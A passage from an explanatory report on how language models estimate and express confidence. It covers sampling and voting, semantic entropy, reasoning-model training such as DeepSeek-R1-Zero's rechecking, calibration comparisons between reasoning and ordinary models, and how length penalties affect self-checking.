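At least some of the missing answers came from sound reasoning that a better verifier could have recognised. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led the same model to correct answers on GSM8K, and over 90% were sound, even on problems that the model rarely solved.

Programming tasks often come with automatic tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. For the 56% figure, a bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the project's tests, but a programmer with a new bug may not have tests that can identify the right fix. The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the problems, sometimes giving different results for the same code.

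Voting is a weaker check than running a test, because a test checks an answer against the task, while voting only compares answers with one another. Voting also can't pick out a right answer that the model seldom gives.

### What disagreement shows

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, use the question of where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born to show why disagreement among samples is useful. In their example, a single reply gives Cambridge with 80% confidence, while repeated samples give Cambridge five times and London twice. Babbage was most likely born in London, so a majority vote would return the wrong answer. But the split shows the user that the model also assigns substantial probability to London, an answer missing from the single reply.

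When a model is asked how confident it is, the number it gives does not always reflect the other answers it could have given. Podolak and Verma cite earlier research in which a model might give answer A with 100% confidence and, in another sample, answer B with 95%. These cannot both be sensible probabilities for the same question. Each number seems to be based only on the answer the model has just written.

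Wang and colleagues found that agreement across samples was strongly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. Sentences are harder to compare because two replies can give the same answer in different words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy to deal with this, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

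To compute it, a program samples several answers, usually about ten. Another language model then decides which answers have the same meaning, by testing whether each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the program puts those answers into one group and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, this is the share of samples in that group. With logarithms to base 2, ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, the five-to-two split over Babbage gives 0.86, and ten different meanings give 3.3. Higher entropy means more uncertainty.

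Semantic entropy is designed for errors that change from one sample to the next. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model can sometimes name the protein variant KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Entropy based on exact wording reached 0.691, and showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true reached 0.698.

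The program can group answers incorrectly. When some replies dated a television service's launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it treated them as different answers and raised a false alarm. Still, the overall result shows that a model's probabilities can contain useful information about its uncertainty that a single assertive answer leaves out.

### More samples or more reasoning

A long chain of reasoning can also produce alternative answers, since the model may write "Cambridge", consider London and then compare the two. Podolak and Verma examined whether this makes stated confidence as informative as semantic entropy. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 270 questions, mostly about facts and mathematics. To control the length of its reasoning, they cut it off at a fixed budget or, if the model stopped early, added the word "Wait" to make it continue. To measure semantic entropy, they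 sampled ten short answers without reasoning.

| Source of confidence | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | Facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 218 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct little better than chance. With about 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions, it did almost as well as semantic entropy, but mathematics required about 3,500 tokens. With the same amount of compute, sampling ten short answers was better for detecting errors, while a single reasoned answer was more often correct. The AUROC scores are not strictly comparable, because the methods judged different sets of answers with different error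 rates.

Podolak and Verma argue that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence it can simply report and must first write out the alternatives. To test this, they had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read only the chain of reasoning and estimate how likely DeepSeek was to give each candidate answer. With chains of about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty predicted errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

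This shows that the written reasoning contained enough information to judge the answers, but it doesn't rule out that the model had another source. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The prompt had also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and the reader could have used those remarks. DeepSeek may also have an internal confidence signal, like the one Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, but report it badly.

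Del and colleagues compared the two approaches more broadly, with three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. Each sample contained a full chain of reasoning. They measured stated confidence, agreement between samples, and the plain average of the two. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the replies that gave the most common answer. The table gives AUROC for each group of subjects.

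| Source of confidence | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Stated, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

On average, the confidence stated in one reasoned reply was more informative than agreement between two replies, partly because two replies can only agree or disagree, which gives a coarse score. Agreement did better on the AIME mathematics contest and in law. In every group, combining both signals over two samples beat using either signal alone over eight, so they apparently help detect different errors.

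The combination is attractive for someone who can't wait long, because running the two chains in parallel doubles the computation but adds little to the wait.

Long reasoning also seems to make agreement less useful. In one of the models, with equal token budgets, agreement was much less informative across long chains than across short replies. Del and colleagues suggest that a model may consider and reject alternatives within a long chain, so some of its uncertainty never appears as differences between final answers. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step reasoning worsens calibration measured by agreement.

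### Choosing between answers to one question

A confidence score can be good for identifying doubtful questions but useless for choosing among several answers to the same question. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model makes two guesses at one question, one right and one wrong, and gives each a confidence of 1/2. It makes three guesses at another question, one right and two wrong, and gives each 1/3. Half of the guesses at 1/2 are right and a third of the guesses at 1/3 are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The second question, where a guess is more likely to be wrong, also gets the lower scores. But the guesses at each question all tie, so choosing by confidence is no better than choosing at random.

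Best-of-n instead needs a verifier that can rank answers to the same question. Suppose a verifier scores the right answer to one question 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.8, then scores the right answer to another question 0.3 and the wrong answer 0.2. It picks the right answer both times, even though its scores are badly calibrated as probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the model's token probabilities, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1% with this weighting, compared with 74.4% when every vote counted equally. The weights made little difference because the model had given its different solutions almost the same probability.

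Calibration training may still help with both calibration across questions and choosing the best answer to one question. Wu and colleagues tested their calibration-trained model on 100 very hard mathematics problems. Using its confidence to select among its answers worked better than majority voting, and better than using the stated confidence of the model trained on ordinary right-or-wrong marks. But a low expected calibration error across questions doesn't show that a confidence score can pick the best answer to one question, so researchers have to test that separately.

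### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling compensates for a model's habits without changing them. Each reply in a vote may be as assertive and unchecked as it would have been alone, and the uncertainty appears only when a program compares the replies. If a product shows only the winning answer, the user gets no more warning than a single reply would give. Because sampling leaves the model's habits unchanged, an improvement from it cannot show whether training for quick answers made the model assertive.

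Comparing replies also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers to science and trivia questions and sampled 15 more replies to each question. They called an answer a self-consistent error if all 15 replies had the same meaning as the original. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which look like confident knowledge when replies are compared, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

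Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an error that every sample repeats has an entropy near zero. The number of such errors also depends on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, which makes samples more alike, and a higher temperature might have produced fewer self-consistent errors.

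Other methods also struggled with self-consistent errors, though they don't fail by definition. When Tan and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as its confidence, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors but only from 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. More samples from the same model are unlikely to fix this, but a different model may help. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activity. Adding the activity of a second model as it processed the same answer improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested.

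## Models trained to reason at length before answering

Training that grades answers only as right or wrong rewards any check that makes a correct answer more likely. If it also allows responses of thousands of tokens without penalizing their length, a model might learn to recheck its work. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside its more polished reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

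### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to recheck its work

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training that started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual step of showing it worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek used a template to tell the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format. It had no term for length, but DeepSeek capped each response at 32,768 tokens and later doubled the cap.

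The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares responses to the same question. The model writes 16 responses, and each gets the score

A = (r − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

where r is its own reward. If four of the 16 are correct and all have the right format, each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. If the correct responses tend to include a recalculation, recalculating becomes more common, although nobody rewarded it directly.

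Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "verify", "mistake" and "wait", and found 5 to 7 times as many as at the start of training. In one response, the model was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps.

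The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length at step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point. The higher cap may have encouraged rechecking, but this was a single run, with no copy trained under the old cap for comparison. Longer responses also contain more words of every kind, so "wait" could have appeared more often even without more rechecking.

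In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give another possible reason why responses grew longer. GRPO divides each response's score by its number of tokens. A wrong response with a score of −0.58 loses 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.000058 if it is 10,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the researchers removed this bias, wrong answers stopped getting longer and the model reasoned about as well as before. Some of the extra length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses may therefore have had nothing to do with useful checking.

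### What the base models already did

The same researchers gave 500 MATH problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait", and one response included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also mentions a replication that found self-reflection at epoch 0, the start of training.

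In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the trained model still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place.

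Models that came to use "wait" often usually picked it up from training data. In OLMo-3, whose developers release every stage of training, the word's frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a late part of pre-training that included reasoning transcripts. Reinforcement learning later raised it from 4.9 to 12.4.

Reinforcement learning can also stop a model from using "Wait". Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions, then trained it with rewards for correct answers. After 400 steps, the model no longer used the word, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and its average response had shrunk from 2,466 tokens to 767. Responses that reached the 3,072-token limit received no reward, which might have encouraged shorter ones, but the word also disappeared when they raised the limit to 8,192.

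A model can recheck a step without writing "wait", so these counts measure vocabulary more directly than behaviour. In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring checking, they gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the beginnings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore made the model much more likely to react to an error, with only a small increase in false alarms.

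The models in these runs had at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has more than 600 billion, so reinforcement learning might do more at that scale. But DeepSeek-V3-Base already showed some rechecking, so reinforcement learning did not create that behaviour from nothing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Rechecks that confirm and rechecks that correct

Rechecking improves accuracy only if it changes wrong answers to right ones. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every place where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

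Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures leave out any correction a model makes before it reaches its first answer. If a model corrects an error partway through a calculation, Kang and colleagues count that as part of a successful first try. Their result therefore applies only to checking done after the first answer.

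Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflection. They took correct reasoning transcripts and cut them off after an answer had appeared once, twice, and so on up to six times, then fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems. Models trained on six answers per transcript were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on one, but 3.75 points of this gain came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer transcripts show several ways of solving the same problem.

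In the Cleisthenes example, the model became more confident after rechecking a correct answer, even though the answer didn't change. A model that rechecks a wrong answer and reaches it again could likewise become more certain of its mistake.

### Confidence in matched pairs of models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four datasets were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two harder exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each model had to reason about the question, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

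By the paper's count, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The detailed results support 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen also had a slightly higher ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). The factual datasets are the most informative because reasoning barely improves accuracy on them, so accuracy gains can't easily mask overconfidence.

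| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
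| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models in the table were less accurate than their counterparts, and their confidence was lower by an even larger margin. GLM-Z1's accuracy was 7 percentage points lower than GLM-4's. Assuming both models were overconfident at every confidence level, GLM-Z1's average confidence was about 11 points lower.

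The result depends partly on how the model expresses its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a probability instead of one of the ten levels, three of the four reasoning models they tested had a higher ECE on NonambigQA than their counterparts, though two of the differences were tiny. Reasoning models were therefore not consistently less overconfident, but all four still had a better AUROC on both factual datasets, meaning they were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

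The cleanest comparison is Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, but the preprint's main results for its thinking mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, in every column, probably because of a copying error. A separate test in which models expressed their confidence only in words, such as "Likely", doesn't have this problem. In that test, thinking lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, where accuracy was almost the same in both modes.

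To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues stopped models after each tenth of their reasoning, much as in the Cleisthenes example. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on nearly every measure. Ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before they had done any reasoning. Making reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point did not reliably help.

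GPT-4.1 then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the model gave a new answer and confidence based on the edited text. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 72% and 73%. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.042 to 0.109 when the edit removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". It rose to 0.161 when the edit removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the answer. ECE was 0.150 with no reasoning, so the model was about as badly calibrated with one-sided reasoning as with none.

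The second edit probably makes alternatives look more important than they are, because it could also remove expressions of doubt. In one published example, the original reasoning includes several countries that might award the Order of the Elephant, and the phrase "I'm not 100% certain" about Denmark. The edited version leaves out both the other countries and the doubt.

Yoon and colleagues also prompted three ordinary models with three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to imitate, and all three models became better calibrated on both factual datasets. GLM-4 improved most, with ECE falling from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. Prompting did not change the models' weights, so the models could already reason in a way that improved their calibration but did not do so by default.

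### Distillation, reinforcement learning and factual questions

Many reasoning models are trained on a stronger model's long chains of reasoning (distillation), and some then go through reinforcement learning. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) separated the two stages by comparing an ordinary model, a distilled model from the same family, and the distilled model after reinforcement learning. The results below are for 32-billion-parameter models. The factual questions come from SimpleQA and FreshQA, and the accuracy and ECE columns cover only the questions that both the ordinary and the reasoning models tried to answer.

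| Model | AIME: accuracy | ECE | GPQA: accuracy | ECE | Factual: accuracy | ECE | Questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 9.7% | 0.752 | 39.4% | 0.411 | 17.4% | 0.591 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (distilled) | 65.7% | 0.240 | 62.6% | 0.217 | 17.5% | 0.640 | 76 |
| Skywork-OR1 (distilled, then reinforcement learning) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 63.6% | 0.174 | 17.1% | 0.600 | 63 |

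Distillation greatly reduced ECE in mathematics and science, but mostly by raising accuracy. Average confidence on the AIME, estimated by adding accuracy and ECE, was about 85% before distillation and 90% after it. Across both model sizes and all four reasoning benchmarks, this estimate rose or fell by less than 8 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 11 to 56 points. AUROC also improved, from 0.695 to 0.813 on the AIME, so the distilled model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

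Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on the confidence of Skywork-OR1. The model was less accurate on the AIME than the distilled model it was trained from, but its estimated confidence fell by more than its accuracy, from about 90% to 70%. The AIME sets had only 60 problems, which each model attempted five times, and the 14-billion-parameter models showed no such fall. Expected calibration error still fell after reinforcement learning on every reasoning benchmark at both sizes, even though one developer had trained on programming and the other on mathematics.

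On factual questions, by contrast, the three 32-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate on the questions they all tried, but the distilled model's estimated confidence was about 5 points higher than the ordinary model's. Reinforcement learning removed most of that increase. At 14 billion parameters, distillation raised estimated confidence by about 7 points while accuracy fell by 2 points, and reinforcement learning hardly helped.

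The distilled models also gave almost no "I don't know" answers. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the distilled one left only 76. On the questions that only the distilled model answered, it was right 3.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%. The hypothesis about fast training predicts this kind of false assertion, but these models were trained to reason slowly.

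Zeng and colleagues checked whether the distilled models rarely declined because they had started from base models, which had never learned to decline. They tested two distilled models that had started from ordinary chat models, and these also rarely declined, leaving only 43 and 78 questions unanswered. The transcripts that the distilled models imitated probably almost always ended in an answer, which could have taught the models to give one every time.

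The loss is not inevitable. DeepSeek-R1 also declined to answer less often than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 (81 questions versus 480), but it was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both models answered. Zeng and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined more often than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

Zeng and colleagues' factual results seem to contradict Yoon and colleagues', since both compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But they used different questions, and SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA. Zeng and colleagues also asked for confidence as a percentage instead of a level described in words. When Yoon and colleagues made a similar request, their distilled model also lost its advantage in ECE on NonambigQA. Slow reasoning apparently gives a model more information about which answers are doubtful,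 but doesn't ensure that it states a low enough number for them.

### Which habits go with correct answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning itself in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open models on six benchmarks, three of text and three that included images. GPT-4o labelled each response for behaviours such as correcting an earlier step or expressing doubt. For each behaviour, the researchers computed

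lift = P(correct, if the behaviour is present) − P(correct, if it is absent)

The table shows how often each behaviour appears in responses across the benchmarks, and the behaviour's lift for text models. The last column compares eight responses to the same question from one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, so question difficulty alone can't explain a difference.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift | Lift within one question |
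|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 points | +27 points |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | 66% (MATH) | 68% (MATH) | +80 | +31 |

Training for reasoning greatly increased the first three behaviours. The fourth had by far the highest lift of the four, but was no more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Most of the gap between the groups remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length, so longer responses don't fully explain it.

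The 80-point lift for well-calibrated confidence is doubtful because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before labelling. It may have been more willing to call a confident response well calibrated when the response was right. Nyandwi and colleagues counter that GPT-4o rarely gave this label to lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was poor. However, GPT-4o also decided which responses were lucky guesses. Kou and colleagues found a related problem in a small audit of OLMo-3, where one AI judge found fewer revisions as reinforcement learning progressed, while human experts found more.

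Self-correction looks more useful when responses to the same question are compared. Comparisons across questions hide some of the benefit, because models correct themselves more on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often. Among responses with at least one detected failure, those with a self-correction were also 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer. These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that rechecking rarely changes a finished answer, because most responses may have no error to correct, and many corrections happen before the first full answer.

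Among responses to the same question, admitting uncertainty had almost no relationship with accuracy. If a model writes "maybe" at every step, the reader can't use the word to find the doubtful steps. When Nyandwi and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to express doubt throughout, its accuracy on MATH fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. The prompt changed several things at once, but the result shows that a model can express more doubt without checking its work better.

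### Does room to think teach checking?

The paired comparisons provide good evidence that reasoning models check their work more than ordinary ones and have a better idea of which answers are right. They provide much weaker evidence that the models learned this from having room to think, because the distilled models were also trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from a model that already rechecked its work. Imitation was enough to produce self-correction in OLMo-3, where Nyandwi and colleagues found it in 34.5% of responses after fine-tuning on reasoning examples, compared with 1.0% in the ordinary branch, before either had gone through reinforcement learning.

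Switching on Qwen3's thinking mode and putting examples of slow reasoning in prompts both improved calibration without further training. Some of the advantage of reasoning models therefore comes from what they write before answering, rather than from a lasting change in how they judge their knowledge.

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty fits the claim more closely. It sharpened OLMo-3's response to inserted errors, and it coincided with far more rechecking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But in most of the runs that Kou and colleagues studied, models became much more accurate without adopting the usual phrases for rechecking, and one model stopped using those phrases despite having plenty of room to reason. A reward for correct answers probably strengthens checking when the model already does some of it and the problems are hard enough for checking to help.

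Researchers could directly test the effect of having room to reason by training two copies of one base model that differ only in their cap on response length, say 1,000 tokens and 30,000 tokens, and then giving both copies the larger cap. DeepSeek changed its model's cap at step 8,200 of training, which resembles half of this experiment.

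## Training reasoning models to be brief

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so many developers put a finished reasoning model through more reinforcement learning that rewards it for using fewer tokens. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether pressure for speed trains a model to stop checking its work, because the model already rechecks its work when this training begins, and the new reward penalizes the tokens each recheck uses.

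### When a check is worth its length

As Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, explain, the conventional method subtracts a length penalty from the reward for a correct answer. In its simplest form, this is

reward = c − β × L

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens and β is the penalty per token. If a check takes m tokens and raises the chance of a right answer by Δ, it adds Δ to the expected reward and costs β × m. The model therefore gains from checking only if

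Δ > β × m

If a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, a 500-token recheck subtracts 0.05 points, so it must raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points to improve the score. On questions the model already gets right 98% of the time, even a perfect check can add only 2 percentage points, so the model scores higher without it. A check that raises accuracy from 60% to 75% would improve the score if it used fewer than 1,500 tokens.

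For the penalty to remove only checks that rarely help, the model has to know which checks those are. For example, a 500-token recheck might add 20 percentage points of accuracy on one question in ten and nothing on the rest, for an average gain of 2 points. If the penalty outweighs that average gain, a model that can't tell the questions apart does best to stop rechecking, even though its accuracy falls. A model that can recognise the doubtful tenth will keep rechecking those questions.

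Many methods penalize length only when the answer is correct. The reward is c × (1 − β × L), where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length in tokens, and β sets the size of the penalty. Length therefore lowers the expected reward less on hard questions, where the model is right less often. With the same penalty and a solution of 2,000 tokens, to avoid lowering the expected reward, a 500-token recheck must raise accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points if the model is right 98% of the time, but by only 1.3 points if it is right 20% of the time.

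Chang and colleagues point out that the size of the length penalty does not always matter under GRPO, the method that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If all the responses to a question are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the penalty's weight, β, cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Two correct responses of 1,000 and 1,500 tokens score +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens. On easy questions, even a tiny penalty can therefore strongly discourage extra checking. Chang and colleagues instead used DAPO, which skips questions whose responses are all right or all wrong.

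### Targets, difficulty and reflection

The simplest length penalties use a fixed target. *LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) describes two well-known examples. L1 states a desired length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. ThinkPrune gives no reward to a response that exceeds a token limit, and lowers the limit as training goes on.

Other methods allow longer responses to harder problems. *SmartThinker* (2026) estimates the best length for each question from the model's own responses, and penalises only correct responses that exceed it. When the correct responses to a question tend to be the long ones, the estimate rises and the penalty can disappear. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) questions the idea behind such methods, because a model's accuracy on a question is a poor guide to whether more reasoning would help. In the same research, a reward for short reasoning at first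 shortened Qwen3-4B's responses without reducing accuracy. Later in training, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer.

A penalty can also apply to particular parts of the reasoning. Chang and colleagues penalise only the text after the model first reaches its final answer, and others penalise words such as "wait". *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalises steps that contribute little. In its experiments, a penalty on total length shortened responses quickly, but accuracy stayed noticeably lower than with the stepwise method.

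### What disappears from shorter responses

Li and colleagues' method, Leash, combines a fixed target with a penalty that changes during training. Its reward is

reward = c − λ × max(0, L/T − 1)

Here c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, T is the target length and λ is the strength of the penalty. Responses shorter than T receive no penalty. The reward can't go below −1, which wrong answers already get, so in practice the penalty affects only correct answers. The training program raises λ when the average response is longer than T and lowers it when the average is shorter.

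They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a target of 4,000 tokens and a starting λ of 0.1. At that λ, a 500-token recheck beyond the target lowers the reward by only 0.0125 points, while a right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one. The recheck therefore raises the expected reward if it adds more than about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, a threshold that increases as λ rises.

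The table shows results on two years of the AIME mathematics contest. The middle rows give the number of words and phrases per response that signal rechecking (such as "recheck" and "wait"), summarising (such as "therefore") and planning (such as "first").

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 16,900 | 6,200 | −63% |
| Rechecking expressions | 9.38 | 3.69 | −61% |
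| Summarising expressions | 63.5 | about 26 | −59% |
| Planning expressions | 30.5 | 9.2 | −70% |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 31.4% | 30.4% | −1.0 points |
| Accuracy, AIME 2025 | 23.1% | 24.6% | +1.5 points |

Rechecking fell by about the same proportion as length. The model used 0.56 rechecking expressions per 1,000 tokens before training and 0.60 afterwards, so the penalty apparently did not reduce checking more than other text. The number of rechecking expressions per response fell to a low of 3.62 and then rose to 3.69. Li and colleagues interpret this rise as the model bringing back some reflection to keep its ability to correct itself, but a change of 0.07 is too small to support that.

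The shorter style seems to persist. In the tests, the model used about a fifth of the 32,768 tokens available. During training, λ had fallen almost to zero by step 450, but responses stayed short.

Accuracy held up less well in a stronger model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 75.5% on four mathematics contests before training. Training with a target of 12,000 tokens shortened its responses by 26% and lowered its accuracy to 74.6%. A target of 8,000 shortened them by 38% and lowered accuracy to 70.1%. The tighter target evidently removed some useful reasoning, but the results don't show whether that reasoning was checking.

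The research on "wait" showed that counting words is a crude way to measure checking. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) used GPT-5 to label every sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating or verifying a result. The next table compares the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with three models trained for brevity. One of the three was trained with Arora and Zanette's method, which penalises a response for being long compared with other responses to the same question.

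| Model | Tokens per response | Tokens spent verifying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 1,131 | 11.4% |
| Arora and Zanette | 5,312 | 528 | 9.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 339 | 8.4% |
| L1 | 2,437 | 170 | 7.0% |

By this measure, verification fell more than length. L1's responses were 75% shorter than the original's but contained 85% less verification. Part of the difference arises because a model can't shorten its restatement of the problem and its answer much, and together these grew from 8% of the text to 18%. Verification also fell as a share of the remaining text, from 12.4% to 8.5%. Analysis of the problem shrank by 83%, almost as much as verification.

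L1 was trained from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of the original model that had already gone through a long run of reinforcement learning, so the length penalty may not explain the whole difference between L1 and the original.

### Penalties on rechecking itself

How much this loss matters depends on which checks disappear. Chang and colleagues distinguish checks on intermediate steps from rechecks of a finished answer. They found that the small DeepSeek model's first complete answer to a MATH-500 problem matched its final answer 95.78% of the time. Across six datasets, about 40% of its reasoning came after that first answer. The proportion was similar for right and wrong answers, so the model rechecked its mistakes at length but rarely corrected them.

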